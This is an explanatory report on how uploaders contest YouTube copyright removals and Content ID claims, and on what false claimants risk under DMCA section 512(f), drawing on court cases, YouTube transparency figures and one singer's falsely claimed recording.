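Until 2026, companies that tolerated repeat infringers appeared to risk very large damages. Sony and other music companies sued Cox, an American internet provider, for continuing to serve customers they had repeatedly accused of downloading music illegally. Cox could not use the safe harbour because it lacked a reasonable policy for disconnecting such customers, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

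On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the case concerned contributory infringement, which is liability for helping someone else infringe. Lower courts had allowed this liability when a company knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. The Supreme Court now requires intent, which means the company must have encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe isn't enough.

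The music companies argued that this would make the safe harbour pointless. The Court answered that the safe harbour is only a defence. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that failing to qualify does not itself create liability. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the broader rule. Sotomayor warned that internet providers no longer realistically faced liability for their customers' infringements, and so had little reason to follow the DMCA's rules.

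YouTube learns of an alleged infringement from a removal request, but after *Cox* that knowledge alone should not make it a contributory infringer. It also hosts so much lawful video that it would be hard to argue that the service is tailored to infringement.

YouTube still faces more legal risk than Cox did. Under vicarious liability, a company can be liable if it profits directly from an infringement that it has the right and ability to stop, even if it doesn't know about the infringement. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case, which Cox had already won in the appeals court because it charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did. YouTube sells advertising on individual videos and can delete any of them, so a claimant would have a better argument against it.

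The safe harbour remains useful against that argument. It excludes platforms that profit directly from infringement they can control, but in 2012 a federal appeals court held in Viacom's lawsuit against YouTube that such control means more than the ability to remove videos. YouTube can therefore keep its protection by continuing to act on notices. YouTube also operates in the European Union, where *Cox* has no effect and a 2019 directive makes large video platforms directly liable for unauthorised uploads unless they meet several conditions, including prompt removal after a notice.

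YouTube also has commercial reasons to keep acting on removal requests. It needs licences from the record companies whose music it carries, and they would object if it stopped. Congress could also respond by making some of the safe-harbour conditions compulsory, one of the options the Congressional Research Service describes.

*Cox* therefore gives YouTube more freedom to question a doubtful request, but little reason to do so. The ruling came more than six months before Shokin found her recording gone in October 2026.

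## How an uploader contests a removal

If YouTube forwards an uploader's counter-notification, the claimant must take legal action or let the video return. YouTube forwarded only about a fifth of the counter-notifications contesting removals from the second half of 2023. It rejected both of Shokin's, so Media Nov never had to decide whether to sue.

### What the uploader has to sign

The Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* lists what a counter-notification must contain under section 512(g):

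1. the uploader's signature
2. the removed material and the place where it appeared
3. a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the uploader believes in good faith that the removal resulted from a mistake or misidentification
4. the uploader's name, address and telephone number, with consent to be sued in a US federal court and to accept legal papers from the claimant.

The uploader swears to a belief that the removal was wrong, while the claimant swears only that it has authority to act for the copyright owner. An honest mistake isn't perjury, but an uploader who knowingly misrepresents that the removal was wrong can owe damages and legal fees to the claimant and the platform.

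The oath posed little risk to Shokin because she had sung and recorded "Bre Petrunko" herself. Disclosing personal details is a bigger problem. According to YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification*, an uploader must give a full legal name and a physical address, and YouTube must share the counter-notification with the claimant. Uploaders worried about this can have a lawyer or other representative file it, but a lawyer would probably charge more than a video like Shokin's earns.

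Shokin was therefore offering her address to a company she had never heard of, which shared its registered address with thousands of other companies. YouTube forwarded neither counter-notification, so Media Nov presumably did not receive her details this way.

### The claimant's deadline

Under section 512(g), a platform that receives a proper counter-notification must promptly send the claimant a copy. It then restores the video 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notification, unless the claimant first reports that it has filed a lawsuit.

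If YouTube had received a proper counter-notification from Shokin on Thursday 15 October 2026 (an invented date), the tenth business day after that would have been 29 October and the fourteenth 4 November. Without a lawsuit, her video would have been back up at least 12 days before Gault's article appeared.

YouTube may instead count the 10 to 14 days from the date it forwards the counter-notification. It does so in an email reproduced in Become The Solution's *YouTube*, a user's guide to the process, though the email may be out of date. If YouTube still counts this way, any time it spends reviewing the counter-notification before forwarding it would lengthen the wait, which could matter to someone whose income depends on the video.

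YouTube accepts two kinds of legal action from the claimant. One is a lawsuit that seeks an order to stop the uploader, not just money. The other, available against uploaders in the United States, is a case before the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal within the Copyright Office. Either action should name the uploader and the particular video. The claimant has to file within the deadline but doesn't have to win, so even a weak lawsuit can keep a video offline. YouTube may remove a restored video again if it receives evidence, according to its *Respond to a counter notification*.

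To sue, Media Nov would have had to identify the work that Shokin had supposedly copied, which it would not do for 404 Media. If the work was American, the company would also have needed a copyright registration, but Koutev's arrangement would not have needed one if it was first published in Bulgaria. The deadline for suing helps uploaders largely because it makes a claimant commit to a specific claim.

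### How YouTube screens counter-notifications

YouTube forwards a counter-notification only if it satisfies all the legal requirements and the uploader clearly explains their right to use the content. The statute requires the uploader to swear that they believe the removal was a mistake, but not to explain why.

YouTube reported that, after review, it forwarded 21.4% of counter-notifications in the second half of 2023 and rejected 75.8%. The rest were in a category for unusual cases. In one of the report's two examples of rejections, the uploader had left out an address. In the other, the uploader had written "I gave credit to the copyright owner", which isn't the same as having permission.

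According to the same report, fewer than 1% of counter-notifications led to a lawsuit. If that figure covers all removals, YouTube forwarded 214 of every 1,000 counter-notifications and claimants sued over fewer than 10. At least 95% of the uploaders whose counter-notifications were forwarded would have faced no lawsuit. YouTube's review is therefore a bigger obstacle for uploaders than the claimant's right to sue.

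Shokin failed this review. In the second rejection, as Gault quotes it, YouTube questioned whether she had "a valid reason" for filing. It did not mention a missing address or signature, so the problem was apparently her explanation. This is odd, because YouTube's example of an acceptable counter-notification comes from a creator who made everything in the video, including the music.

Shokin may have explained her case badly, but the text of her counter-notifications is not public. If she wrote only that "Bre Petrunko" is in the public domain, a reviewer could reasonably have answered that this doesn't give her the right to use somebody else's recording. If she mentioned Loopmasters and the royalties, a hurried reviewer might have concluded that another company owned the recording of her voice. "I sang this traditional song and recorded it myself" would have been harder to misunderstand.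 But Shokin wasn't a lawyer, and YouTube could have asked her who made the recording.

YouTube has good reasons to screen counter-notifications. Someone who uploads a stolen film can file one under a false name, and the film's owner would then have to sue to keep the film from being restored. A studio that received a thousand of these would need a thousand lawsuits. Screening also protects uploaders who misunderstand copyright. Without it, the person who "gave credit" would have sent the copyright owner a home address and what amounts to an admission.

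These reasons justify rejecting false names and hopeless explanations, but not necessarily three-quarters of all counter-notifications. YouTube doesn't publish how many of its rejections were mistakes. It also says it can't decide who owns a work, but it comes close to doing so when it judges whether an uploader has explained their right to use one. Shokin had to explain her rights for her counter-notification to go forward, while Media Nov had to explain where its rights came from only if YouTube asked.

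An uploader can file again after a rejection, as Shokin did, or ask the claimant to withdraw the request, as YouTube advised her to do.

### Does a platform risk anything by restoring a video?

Alfred Steiner, the copyright lawyer who spoke to 404 Media, thought YouTube seemed more cautious than it needed to be. According to Novaknown, he said many platforms restore a video when the uploader claims to have the rights, because "if they just put it back, they're at no risk".

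Steiner is right about a platform that follows the statutory procedure, because section 512(g)(4) protects it from liability for copyright infringement when it restores the video. The platform must forward the counter-notification and wait at least 10 business days without hearing of a lawsuit. If the video infringes, the claimant can still sue the uploader.

Section 512(g)(4) would not protect a platform that "just put it back" on the day the uploader complained, because the platform would not have waited the 10 days. Nor would it protect a platform that restored a video when the counter-notification lacked something essential. Without that protection, the platform would be liable only if the claimant proved that the video infringed and that the platform was responsible. The platform's responsibility has become harder to prove since the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*. TorrentFreak's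 *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* says the software platform GitHub has drawn attention to this change, and describes the ruling as giving platforms more room to side with developers.

YouTube needs rules that work both for videos like Shokin's, where the risk of immediate restoration would have been tiny, and for pirated films, where it could be considerable.

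A platform also takes some legal risk when it refuses to restore a video. If it ignores a proper counter-notification, it loses its statutory protection against the uploader's claims over the removal. YouTube lost that protection when it rejected Shokin's counter-notifications if they met the requirements of section 512(g). But section 512(g) doesn't give an uploader a right to have the video restored, so she would need another ground for suing, such as breach of contract. The terms of service, which YouTube writes, have long limited its liability to a user, typically to the greater of $500 and the user's last year of payments.

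Steiner's point therefore explains why YouTube could safely have forwarded Shokin's counter-notification, but gives it no strong reason to.

### Disputing a Content ID claim

An uploader disputes a Content ID claim through a different procedure, in which YouTube lets the claimant make the first two decisions. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant has 30 days after a dispute to release the claim, reinstate it or send a removal request. Otherwise, the claim expires.

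If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader may be able to appeal, though some uploaders must verify their identity first. According to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*, the claimant then has seven days to respond. It can't reinstate the claim again and must send a removal request to pursue it. If the claim blocked the video, an eligible uploader can appeal without disputing the claim first.

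The uploader can answer a removal request at this point with a counter-notification, which goes through the same screening as Shokin's. If both sides use all the time they have, the whole process takes about eight weeks, not counting YouTube's reviews.

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | The video meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content ID dispute | The claimant | 30 days | Usually online |
| Content ID appeal | The claimant | 7 days | Usually online |
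| Screening of a counter-notification | YouTube | No fixed limit | Offline |
| After YouTube forwards it | The claimant, by suing or not | 10 business days | Offline |

YouTube says it leaves disputes to claimants because it doesn't know who licensed what. This makes sense when two companies disagree about a contract, but it also lets a claimant acting in bad faith reject the dispute. Such a claimant doesn't have to make a legal statement until it requests a removal.

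If both the uploader and the claimant want advertisements on a claimed video, YouTube holds the income during the dispute and pays it to the winner. According to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, if the uploader disputes the claim within five days, YouTube holds all the income since the claim began, but after that it holds only income from the day the uploader files the dispute.

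For example, suppose a video earns $2 a day and receives a claim on 1 October. An uploader who disputes it on 4 October and wins receives all the income, but one who disputes it on 11 October loses the first ten days' income, $20, even if the claim was false. The five-day rule also applies at the appeal.

Uploaders can also clear a claim without contesting it, by muting the song, cutting out that part of the video or replacing the music. Rijo (2026) reported in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* that, since November 2026, creators outside the European Economic Area have also been able to swap a claimed song for an AI-generated instrumental. A swap could help someone with a pop song playing behind a cooking video, but not Shokin, whose video consisted of the song.

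### Few disputes, but how many errors?

Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 Content ID claims in 2025, or 0.51% of the total, according to YouTube figures reported by TorrentFreak. The figures for the second half of 2023 were similar, except that uploaders won fewer of their appeals.

| | July–December 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 1,016,137,305 | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 0.41% | 0.51% |
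| Disputes that uploaders won | 66.39% | 67.42% |
| Appeals that uploaders won | 54.29% | 75% |
| Cases at the last stage | 2,996 | 10,698 |
| Share leading to a lawsuit | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The last stage in the 2023 report is a counter-notification against a removal that followed a failed appeal. In 2025, about one claim in 234,000 reached the last stage, which probably means the same thing in that year's figure. Fewer than 107 of those cases ended in a lawsuit.

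Uploaders successfully dispute 0.34% of claims. That is the error rate only if everyone who receives a false claim disputes it. If only one in ten does, the error rate is 3.4%.

Uploaders have many reasons not to dispute a false claim. The video usually stays online, and the lost income may be a few cents. Some uploaders never notice the claim, and others don't know it is false. A person who used a public domain recording may assume that a large company has checked its facts. In the audit by Arnórsson and colleagues, Content ID claimed nearly half of the videos that should have received no claim, so a low dispute rate can coexist with many errors, at least for classical music.

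Fear of a strike probably matters more at the next stage, the appeal. In the second half of 2023, uploaders lost about 1.4 million disputes and appealed only 6% of them. Some of those who didn't appeal had no case. But the claimant can respond to an appeal with a removal request, which can lead to a strike, and three strikes can get an entire channel terminated. A musician with ten years of videos may sensibly give up the income from one of them, even if the claim is false.

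The 67% success rate is also hard to interpret. It includes claims that expired because the claimant did not answer, and an owner with a good claim can miss a deadline. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 29 successful disputes, in which claimants approved 8 and left the other 21 unanswered for a month, until the claims expired.

YouTube presents the figures as evidence that uploaders have "real recourse". The digital rights group EFF welcomed YouTube's first report, which covered early 2021, but objected to its "spin". EFF thought the spin was meant to calm the major studios and labels.

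Uploaders challenge removals much more often than they challenge Content ID claims. They filed counter-notifications against 9.9% of webform removals in 2025, up from 7.5% in the second half of 2023. A removal hurts an uploader more than losing a share of the advertising money, so uploaders have more reason to object. The public webform also attracts more false requests.

That 9.9% amounts to just over 267,000 counter-notifications. If YouTube still forwarded them at its 2023 rate, about 57,000 reached the claimant and some 200,000 did not. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report*, discussing the early figures, notes that YouTube makes counter-notifications easier to file than most hosts do, though Shokin's experience suggests that what follows filing is harder.

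### Complaints under EU law

In the European Union, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation, requires platforms to offer a free complaint procedure for at least six months after they remove something. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform can't rely on automation alone. When an uploader contests a copyright removal on a large sharing platform, Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive separately requires human review, which is close to what Shokin wanted when she asked to speak to a human being.

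If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the uploader take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This costs the uploader little or nothing, and the body should normally decide within 90 days. Its decision does not bind the platform, which could still keep the video offline. But the body would have to consider the uploader's evidence, and the platform would have to engage with the process in good faith.

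A US uploader probably can't use either article. The regulation covers services offered to people and businesses established or located in the EU, so coverage depends on where the uploader is, not where viewers watch the video. If Shokin is the US-based singer credited in the sample pack and still lives in the United States, she would have no right to complain under the regulation.

Media Nov's Irish registration doesn't change this, because Shokin's rights depend on her own location. But Article 20 also covers people and organisations that report content, so if YouTube had refused the removal request, the registration could have let Media Nov challenge the refusal through the EU complaint procedure.

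YouTube accepts counter-notifications from organisations that represent users under Article 86 of the regulation, but the organisation must state that it is acting for a YouTube user in the EU. Such an organisation could help a Bulgarian singer in Shokin's position with the paperwork, though the counter-notification would still have to meet YouTube's usual requirements.

### Going public

An email from a journalist worked for Shokin. Other YouTube users had complained publicly for years, usually in their own videos. Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein (2024), in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, studied 135 such videos from 2019 to 2023.

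The creators complained mainly about false claims that ignored fair use or were used to harass, censor or extort. Content ID accounted for 98% of copyright claims, but creators criticised abuse of the manual reporting tools nearly twice as often as automated claims, which makes sense because removals do more harm. They also described long appeals, vague messages from YouTube and the danger of giving personal details to a claimant.

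Almost none of the creators suggested leaving YouTube. Many had tried the official procedures without success and then asked their viewers and other creators to spread the word. According to Hallinan and colleagues, complaints about fellow creators can work as a kind of community policing, while creators who complain about YouTube and large companies are trying to change how the platform applies its rules.

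The study describes what people said and whom they blamed, but gives no success rate. Its sample is made up of people who chose to complain in public, mostly men making videos in English. About half of the videos had more than 50,000 views, and 14 had more than a million. Someone with an audience that large can embarrass a company without a journalist's help, but Shokin had only one popular video, which YouTube had removed.

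Publicity can reverse a decision within minutes, as it did for Shokin, but it can't resolve hundreds of thousands of counter-notifications a year. Reporters look for unusual stories, such as a company with 500 channels claiming a folk singer's own voice. They may not cover the next ten people with the same problem, because the story will no longer be new.

### When a distributor removes the music

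Because Shokin had uploaded the video herself, YouTube told her who had complained and gave her a procedure for responding, though it worked badly. A musician who releases songs through a distributor may not get either the complainant's name or a way to respond.

In autumn 2026, a friend asked Josh Sahunta, a singer-songwriter in Nashville, why he had taken down his 2022 album *Mellowdrama*, which is how he learned it was gone. The album was unavailable on Spotify and soon disappeared from Apple Music, YouTube and other services, according to ROMBO Magazine's *DistroKid Removes Independent Artists' Albums Amid UMG Copyright Suit* (2026). His distributor, DistroKid, had flagged his account and frozen his royalties.

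DistroKid's support staff eventually told Sahunta that they had flagged the album for copyright infringement. They did not say which recordings he had supposedly copied or who had made the claim. Sahunta said he had written and recorded the album himself. After several unanswered emails, he posted about it on Instagram in early October, and other artists replied with similar stories.

DistroKid then confirmed that it had removed "a very small number of recordings" in response to claims by Universal Music Group, and said it regretted the disruption. Universal had sued DistroKid in September for copyright infringement and deceptive business practices, alleging that people used the service to spread AI-generated recordings. DistroKid disputes the allegations. Universal had not responded to ROMBO Magazine, a small music publication, so the claims against Sahunta's album may have had a basis that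 hasn't become public.

A counter-notification to YouTube would be a poor remedy for someone in Sahunta's position. It answers a removal request that YouTube has accepted against an upload. If the distributor itself withdraws an album from every service, there may be no such request, and the musician didn't deliver the music to those services. His first recourse is against the distributor, under a contract the distributor wrote. He might argue that the distributor is also a hosting platform and should follow section 512(g), but that question would be for a lawyer and possibly a court.

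The distributor also has its own interests to protect. When DistroKid removed the recordings, it was facing a lawsuit from the world's largest music company, and one musician's subscription is worth very little by comparison. Musicians can switch distributors, but the new one may ask about the infringement claim, and switching doesn't by itself release the frozen royalties.

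## What a false claim costs the claimant

Media Nov has paid no known penalty for its removal request against Shokin's video, and US law makes one unlikely. Section 512(f) of the DMCA lets the victim of a false request sue, but only if the claimant knew the request was false, so a careless company is less likely to be held liable than a dishonest one. Most of the false claimants who have paid had impersonated someone, demanded money from their victims or ignored the lawsuit against them.

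### What section 512(f) punishes

Section 512(f) applies to anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" in a removal request that material infringes copyright. If the platform removes the material because of that statement, the claimant owes damages, including legal costs, to anyone injured as a result, who could be the uploader, the real copyright owner or the platform. The rule covers only statements made under section 512, so it probably doesn't apply to Content ID claims, which are part of YouTube's private system.

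In comments to the House of Representatives, EFF (2020) quotes a Senate committee that wanted to keep platforms from disabling material "without proper justification". Law professor Loren (2011) thought section 512(f) could restrain copyright owners if people took it seriously, but found that few had sued under it.

The main precedent is *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In 2007 Stephanie Lenz uploaded a 29-second video of her children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". An assistant at Universal, which enforced Prince's copyrights, found the video by searching YouTube and added it to a removal request that listed more than 200 videos. Universal's guidelines required him to check whether the song was the focus of a video, but did not mention fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying.

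The court held that a claimant must consider fair use before sending a request, but the claimant's belief that a video infringes only has to be sincere, not reasonable. The court repeated its 2004 ruling that a copyright owner isn't liable for an unknowing mistake, even an unreasonable one.

Wilful blindness can count as knowledge, but it is hard to prove. The uploader must show that the claimant believed there was a high probability that the video was lawful and deliberately avoided finding out. Lenz had no evidence that Universal held that belief. The court left a jury to decide her other argument, that Universal had never considered fair use, but the two sides settled in 2018, eleven years after she sued.

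Judge Milan Smith, who dissented in part, would have made the test easier to meet. In Smith's view, it is enough that a claimant knows it hasn't considered fair use, because the claimant then also knows it has no basis for its statement. This reasoning would threaten many bulk claims, but the other two judges did not adopt it.

*Lenz* also leaves it unclear how the standard applies to software. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *9th Circuit Sides With Fair Use in Dancing Baby Takedown Case*, the court's first opinion suggested that algorithmic filtering might be an acceptable middle ground. The court removed that remark when it amended the opinion in March 2016. If nobody at a company looked at a video before requesting its removal, the company can argue that nobody knew the request was false. The uploader can answer that nobody held the good-faith belief the company declared,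 either. The company would probably reply that it sincerely trusted its software, and under *Lenz* that might be enough.

A claimant can escape liability for a false claim that resulted from human carelessness. The musician Jordan White had a non-exclusive licence for a beat he used in his song "Oi!". Universal owned a recording by the rapper Playboi Carti that contained the same beat, but not the beat itself. A Universal employee noticed the match, assumed that White had copied the recording and had "Oi!" taken down. White had discussed his licence with other people at Universal, but the court considered only what this employee knew, and White lost. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Record Label Sends Bogus Takedown Notice, Defeats 512(f) Claim Anyway* (2024) calls the result lamentable but consistent with earlier cases. If a shared sample caused the claim against Shokin, Media Nov could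 use the same defence.

### Rulings from 2025 and 2026

Eric Goldman, the law professor who writes the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, has followed section 512(f) cases for years. The table draws on three of his posts: *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* (2025), *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* (2026) and *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*.

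| Case | What the claimant did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Underwood v. Coallier*, August 2025 | Claimed rights in all of Shakespeare's plays | Uploader won by default |
| *Ningbo Yituo v. GoPlus*, October 2025 | Used copyright in a drawing to remove a rival's washing machines from Amazon | Claimant won |
| *Doeman v. George*, January 2026 | Claimed a whole song after singing on three seconds of it | Magistrate judge recommended about $19,000, by default |
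| *Pandvil v. Pino*, March 2026 | Had a lucrative Fortnite island removed | $501,000 plus $10,000 in fees and costs, by default |
| *Sosa v. YouTube*, May 2026 | Claimed that a video infringed the film *The Batman* | Uploader may continue |
| *Channel 781 v. WCAC*, August 2026 | Removed a local news channel's clips of council meetings | Claimant won |

All three plaintiffs who won in the table won by default, meaning the other side didn't defend itself and nobody contested the evidence. Uploaders rarely win contested cases, but Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A 512(f) Plaintiff Wins at Trial!* reports one such win in a dispute over car stickers.

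*Channel 781* shows how little checking a claimant needs to do. The employee who sent the requests had read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use, and he left out clips he thought might qualify. The court accepted this as sincere and held that the claimant's alleged wish to censor the channel made no difference. EFF, which represented the channel, plans to appeal. EFF's *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026) says the requests led YouTube to disable the entire account days before a local election.

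*Sosa* is more encouraging for uploaders. The judge held that the uploader, Sosa, had adequately alleged that the video did not infringe the film and that anyone who watched the video would have seen this. The judge has not decided whether it did infringe. The two sides can now gather evidence of what checks Warner Brothers required and whether its agents made them. An uploader who gets this far can demand a company's internal records, which may be the only way to find out what the company knew.

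### Shokin's chances

To win under section 512(f), Shokin would have to prove four things:

1. Media Nov told YouTube that her video infringed a copyright, and this was false.
2. Media Nov knew it was false, or was wilfully blind.
3. YouTube removed the video because of that statement.
4. The removal harmed her.

The third is easy, but the first is harder than it looks, because the court in *Ningbo Yituo* held that section 512(f) covers false statements about infringement but not about ownership. If other courts agree, Shokin would have to show that her video did not infringe the work Media Nov named, not just that the company owned nothing. She would need a copy of the removal request to know which work that was. In an earlier ruling in *Sosa*, the judge complained that neither side had produced the request.

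*Underwood* is the closest parallel to Shokin's situation and the most helpful to her. Coallier had copyright only in translations of two Shakespeare plays, neither of which appeared on Underwood's channel, but claimed rights in all the plays. A company that held rights in Koutev's arrangement and used them against anyone who sang "Bre Petrunko" would be making much the same mistake. Unlike Coallier, however, Media Nov might defend a case against it.

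The main obstacle would be proving that Media Nov knew its claim was false when it sent the request. Its refusal to name the work and its odd reason for withdrawing both look bad, but they came after the removal. So did the emails from Shokin and Loopmasters, which the company says went to its spam folder. None of this shows what anyone at Media Nov believed at the time of the request. Internal records might, particularly if other musicians had already complained about the same tool and the company kept using it unchanged.

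At the earlier estimate of $60 a year in advertising income, seven weeks offline would have cost Shokin about $8. *Lenz* allows nominal damages, a token sum for an injury that is hard to price, and she could also ask for the cost of any legal help with her counter-notifications. In *Doeman*, the lost streaming income was $360.63, while lawyers' fees for the lawsuit were about $14,600 of the recommended award. The Ninth Circuit did not decide in *Lenz* whether a plaintiff can recover the costs of the section 512(f) lawsuit itself, so a lawyer could not count on being paid even after winning.

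Suing under state law instead is risky. Courts often hold that section 512(f) displaces state claims, such as interference with business, over false takedown requests. Ningbo Yituo brought such a claim, and the court ordered it to pay $27,000 towards its opponent's legal fees.

### Suing an Irish company

The Copyright Claims Board can't hear a claim against Media Nov. According to the Board's *I Want to File a Misrepresentation Claim*, the respondent must live or be based in the United States, and the person suing must supply a US postal address. Media Nov's Los Angeles telephone number doesn't make it a US resident. If the person who signed the removal request lives in the United States, Shokin might be able to name that person instead, but a respondent can opt out of the Board's procedure.

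The Board also requires proof that the respondent actually knew the statement was false. It can award up to $30,000, but only for losses the victim can prove, so even if Media Nov had been American, it might have owed Shokin very little.

A federal court can sometimes hear a case against a foreign claimant. In 2008 an appeals court allowed two eBay sellers in Colorado to sue a British company in their home state over a notice sent to eBay in California. In *Automattic v. Steiner*, Automattic and a student journalist sued the British sender of a false notice, who never responded. The court awarded them about $25,000, mostly in lawyers' fees. *Judge Awards WordPress Owner Damages in False DMCA Takedown Case* (Esquenet and Bulger, 2015) describes this as the first award of money damages for such a notice.

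Shokin would then have to collect, and Irish courts generally enforce a foreign judgment only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or accepted its court's authority. If Media Nov ignored a US lawsuit, a default judgment might be unenforceable in Ireland. She could sue in Ireland instead, but she would probably need a different legal basis, because section 512(f) is US law, as well as an Irish lawyer and enough money to cover the company's legal costs if she lost.

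### False claimants who paid

In early 2019 Christopher Brady, from Nebraska, began accusing small Minecraft channels of stealing his videos. Tubefilter's *YouTube Sues User Who Allegedly Tried To Extort ‘Minecraft’ Creators* (2019) reports that he gave YouTube links to the supposed originals. He then offered to withdraw the claims for money. In one message he asked for $150 through PayPal or $75 in bitcoin.

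Two of his targets complained publicly, and YouTube sued him under section 512(f) that August. He settled within two months, apologised and admitted to sending dozens of false requests. He also agreed to pay $25,000, send no more false requests and stop hiding his identity on Google's services. Techdirt's *Guy Who Tried To Extort YouTubers With Bogus DMCA Takedowns* (2019) suggested that the payment would probably cover roughly what YouTube spent on legal bills. According to Tubefilter (2019), YouTube planned to give the money to a nonprofit that supports creators.

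Brady's ransom demands made it very hard for him to argue that he had made an honest mistake. Such schemes continue. *‘I terminated this channel’*, an investigation by the reporting network OCCRP, describes a man who got the news outlet Monitori's channel removed, then offered to withdraw his complaints for $380 per video.

Nicholas Minor acted out of anger rather than greed after Bungie, which makes the game Destiny 2, removed a video he had kept online for eight years. He created an account in the name of a supposed Bungie employee and sent YouTube 96 false removal requests against other people's Destiny videos and some of Bungie's own. TorrentFreak's *YouTuber Liable For Bogus DMCA Notice “Awareness Campaign” Targeting Bungie* reports that he wanted to "raise awareness" of flaws in the removal process.

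The court ruled for Bungie in March 2024 without a trial. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bungie Beats Destiny 2 YouTuber in Fake Copyright Takedowns Case* (2024), Minor admitted that he knowingly sent the requests without authority. He did not oppose Bungie's motion.

The two sides then agreed on a judgment of $8.1 million, or $150,000 for each of 54 Bungie works, as TorrentFreak's *$8.1m Damages Agreed By YouTuber & Bungie For 96 Bogus DMCA Notices* reports. This sum is a poor guide to what a false request normally costs. The agreement describes it as statutory damages, which are set by law and need no proof of loss, but section 512(f) provides only for damages the victim has incurred. No judge had to decide whether Bungie could have won that much, and the agreement doesn't show that Minor could pay it.

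The largest known scheme used Content ID. Starting in 2017, two Arizona men, Jose Teran and Webster Batista, falsely claimed rights in more than 50,000 songs through their company, MediaMuv. They got access to Content ID through another company and collected more than $23 million in royalties that belonged to other people. Both pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a federal judge sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison.

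Prosecutors charged the two men with conspiracy, wire fraud and money laundering, not with violating section 512(f). MediaMuv left several years of bank records of payments for music it had no rights to, which made an innocent explanation implausible. The case shows that a false claim of ownership can be a serious crime, but the perjury penalty for lying in an ordinary removal request seems to go unenforced. Goldman says no one has ever been prosecuted for perjury for falsely claiming ownership in one.

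Large-scale abuse doesn't always lead to a payment. In *Google v. Van Duc*, Google accused the defendants of making false claims against 117,000 items in its search results. The defendants did not defend themselves. Google had not asked for money, but it got a court order forbidding them to make more false claims.

### What platforms can do

YouTube can close the accounts of people who abuse its removal tools, and it can withdraw a company's access to Content ID. It has said it closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools. That is a large number compared with the roughly 300,000 people and companies that used the public webform in 2025, but someone who opened an account only to send false requests loses little when it is closed. Media Nov would lose far more if YouTube also closed its 500 channels. Distributors can also punish their clients, as Vydia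 did when it banned the user who claimed Murphy Campbell's recordings.

YouTube can act without proving in court that the claimant knew the claim was false, so its sanctions could deter false claims better than section 512(f). But YouTube has to notice the abuse first. A withdrawn request could look like a dispute the two sides resolved themselves, unless someone at YouTube asks why the claimant withdrew it. Nobody has reported any sanction against Media Nov.

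Under Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform must warn anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" notices, and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. It must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of the sender's total, how serious they are and, where possible, the sender's intent.

A notice is manifestly unfounded only if an ordinary person could see that it is unfounded without any real analysis. An unknown company's claim to own the video of a woman singing might meet that test once somebody had heard her explanation, but a claim based on Koutev's arrangement would not, because an ordinary person would need the score to judge it. Suspension also requires frequent abuse, so Shokin's case alone would not justify it. If Media Nov had sent 1,000 requests and 300 were this poor, YouTube would have a much stronger reason to act,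 but it would have to connect the complaints of 300 separate uploaders.

Platforms must publish how many senders they suspend under Article 23. They don't have to name those senders, so an uploader can't use the figures to check whether a particular claimant has been suspended before.

### When a false claim pays

For someone who cares only about money, a false claim is worth sending if:

**Expected gain > filing cost + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)**

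The figures below are illustrative. The penalty is about the size of the *Doeman* award. The gain of 50 cents could be the ad revenue from 250 views at $2 per 1,000, or the average return if one uploader in 760 pays a $380 ransom. Filing by hand takes ten minutes of work, paid at $12 an hour.

| Per claim | By hand | Automated | Automated, with more enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
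| Filing cost | $2.00 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Chance of a $19,000 penalty | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected penalty | $0.19 | $0.19 | $1.90 |
| Profit or loss | −$1.69 | +$0.30 | −$1.41 |

The cost of filing, rather than the fear of a penalty, stops the person working by hand. Automation removes most of that cost. A company that sent 100,000 automated claims could expect to make $30,000, even after paying one penalty. It would break even if the chance of a penalty per claim rose to about one in 39,000.

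Automation may also lower the average gain, because software that claims everything will claim many videos worth nothing, but at a cent per claim the claimant can afford them. It could also lower the chance of a penalty for each claim, since a company that never looks at a video is harder to convict of knowing that its claim was false. But thousands of claims leave a pattern that a platform or prosecutor can find, as MediaMuv's did. The penalty can also grow with the number of claims, because one lawsuit or account closure can cover them all.

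This model fits a ransom or a Content ID scheme better than it fits Media Nov's removal request, which may have been a mistake with no expected gain. But it still explains why the company would not spend ten minutes on a check to prevent such a mistake. The check would cost two dollars, more than ten times the expected penalty.

### Making false claims more expensive

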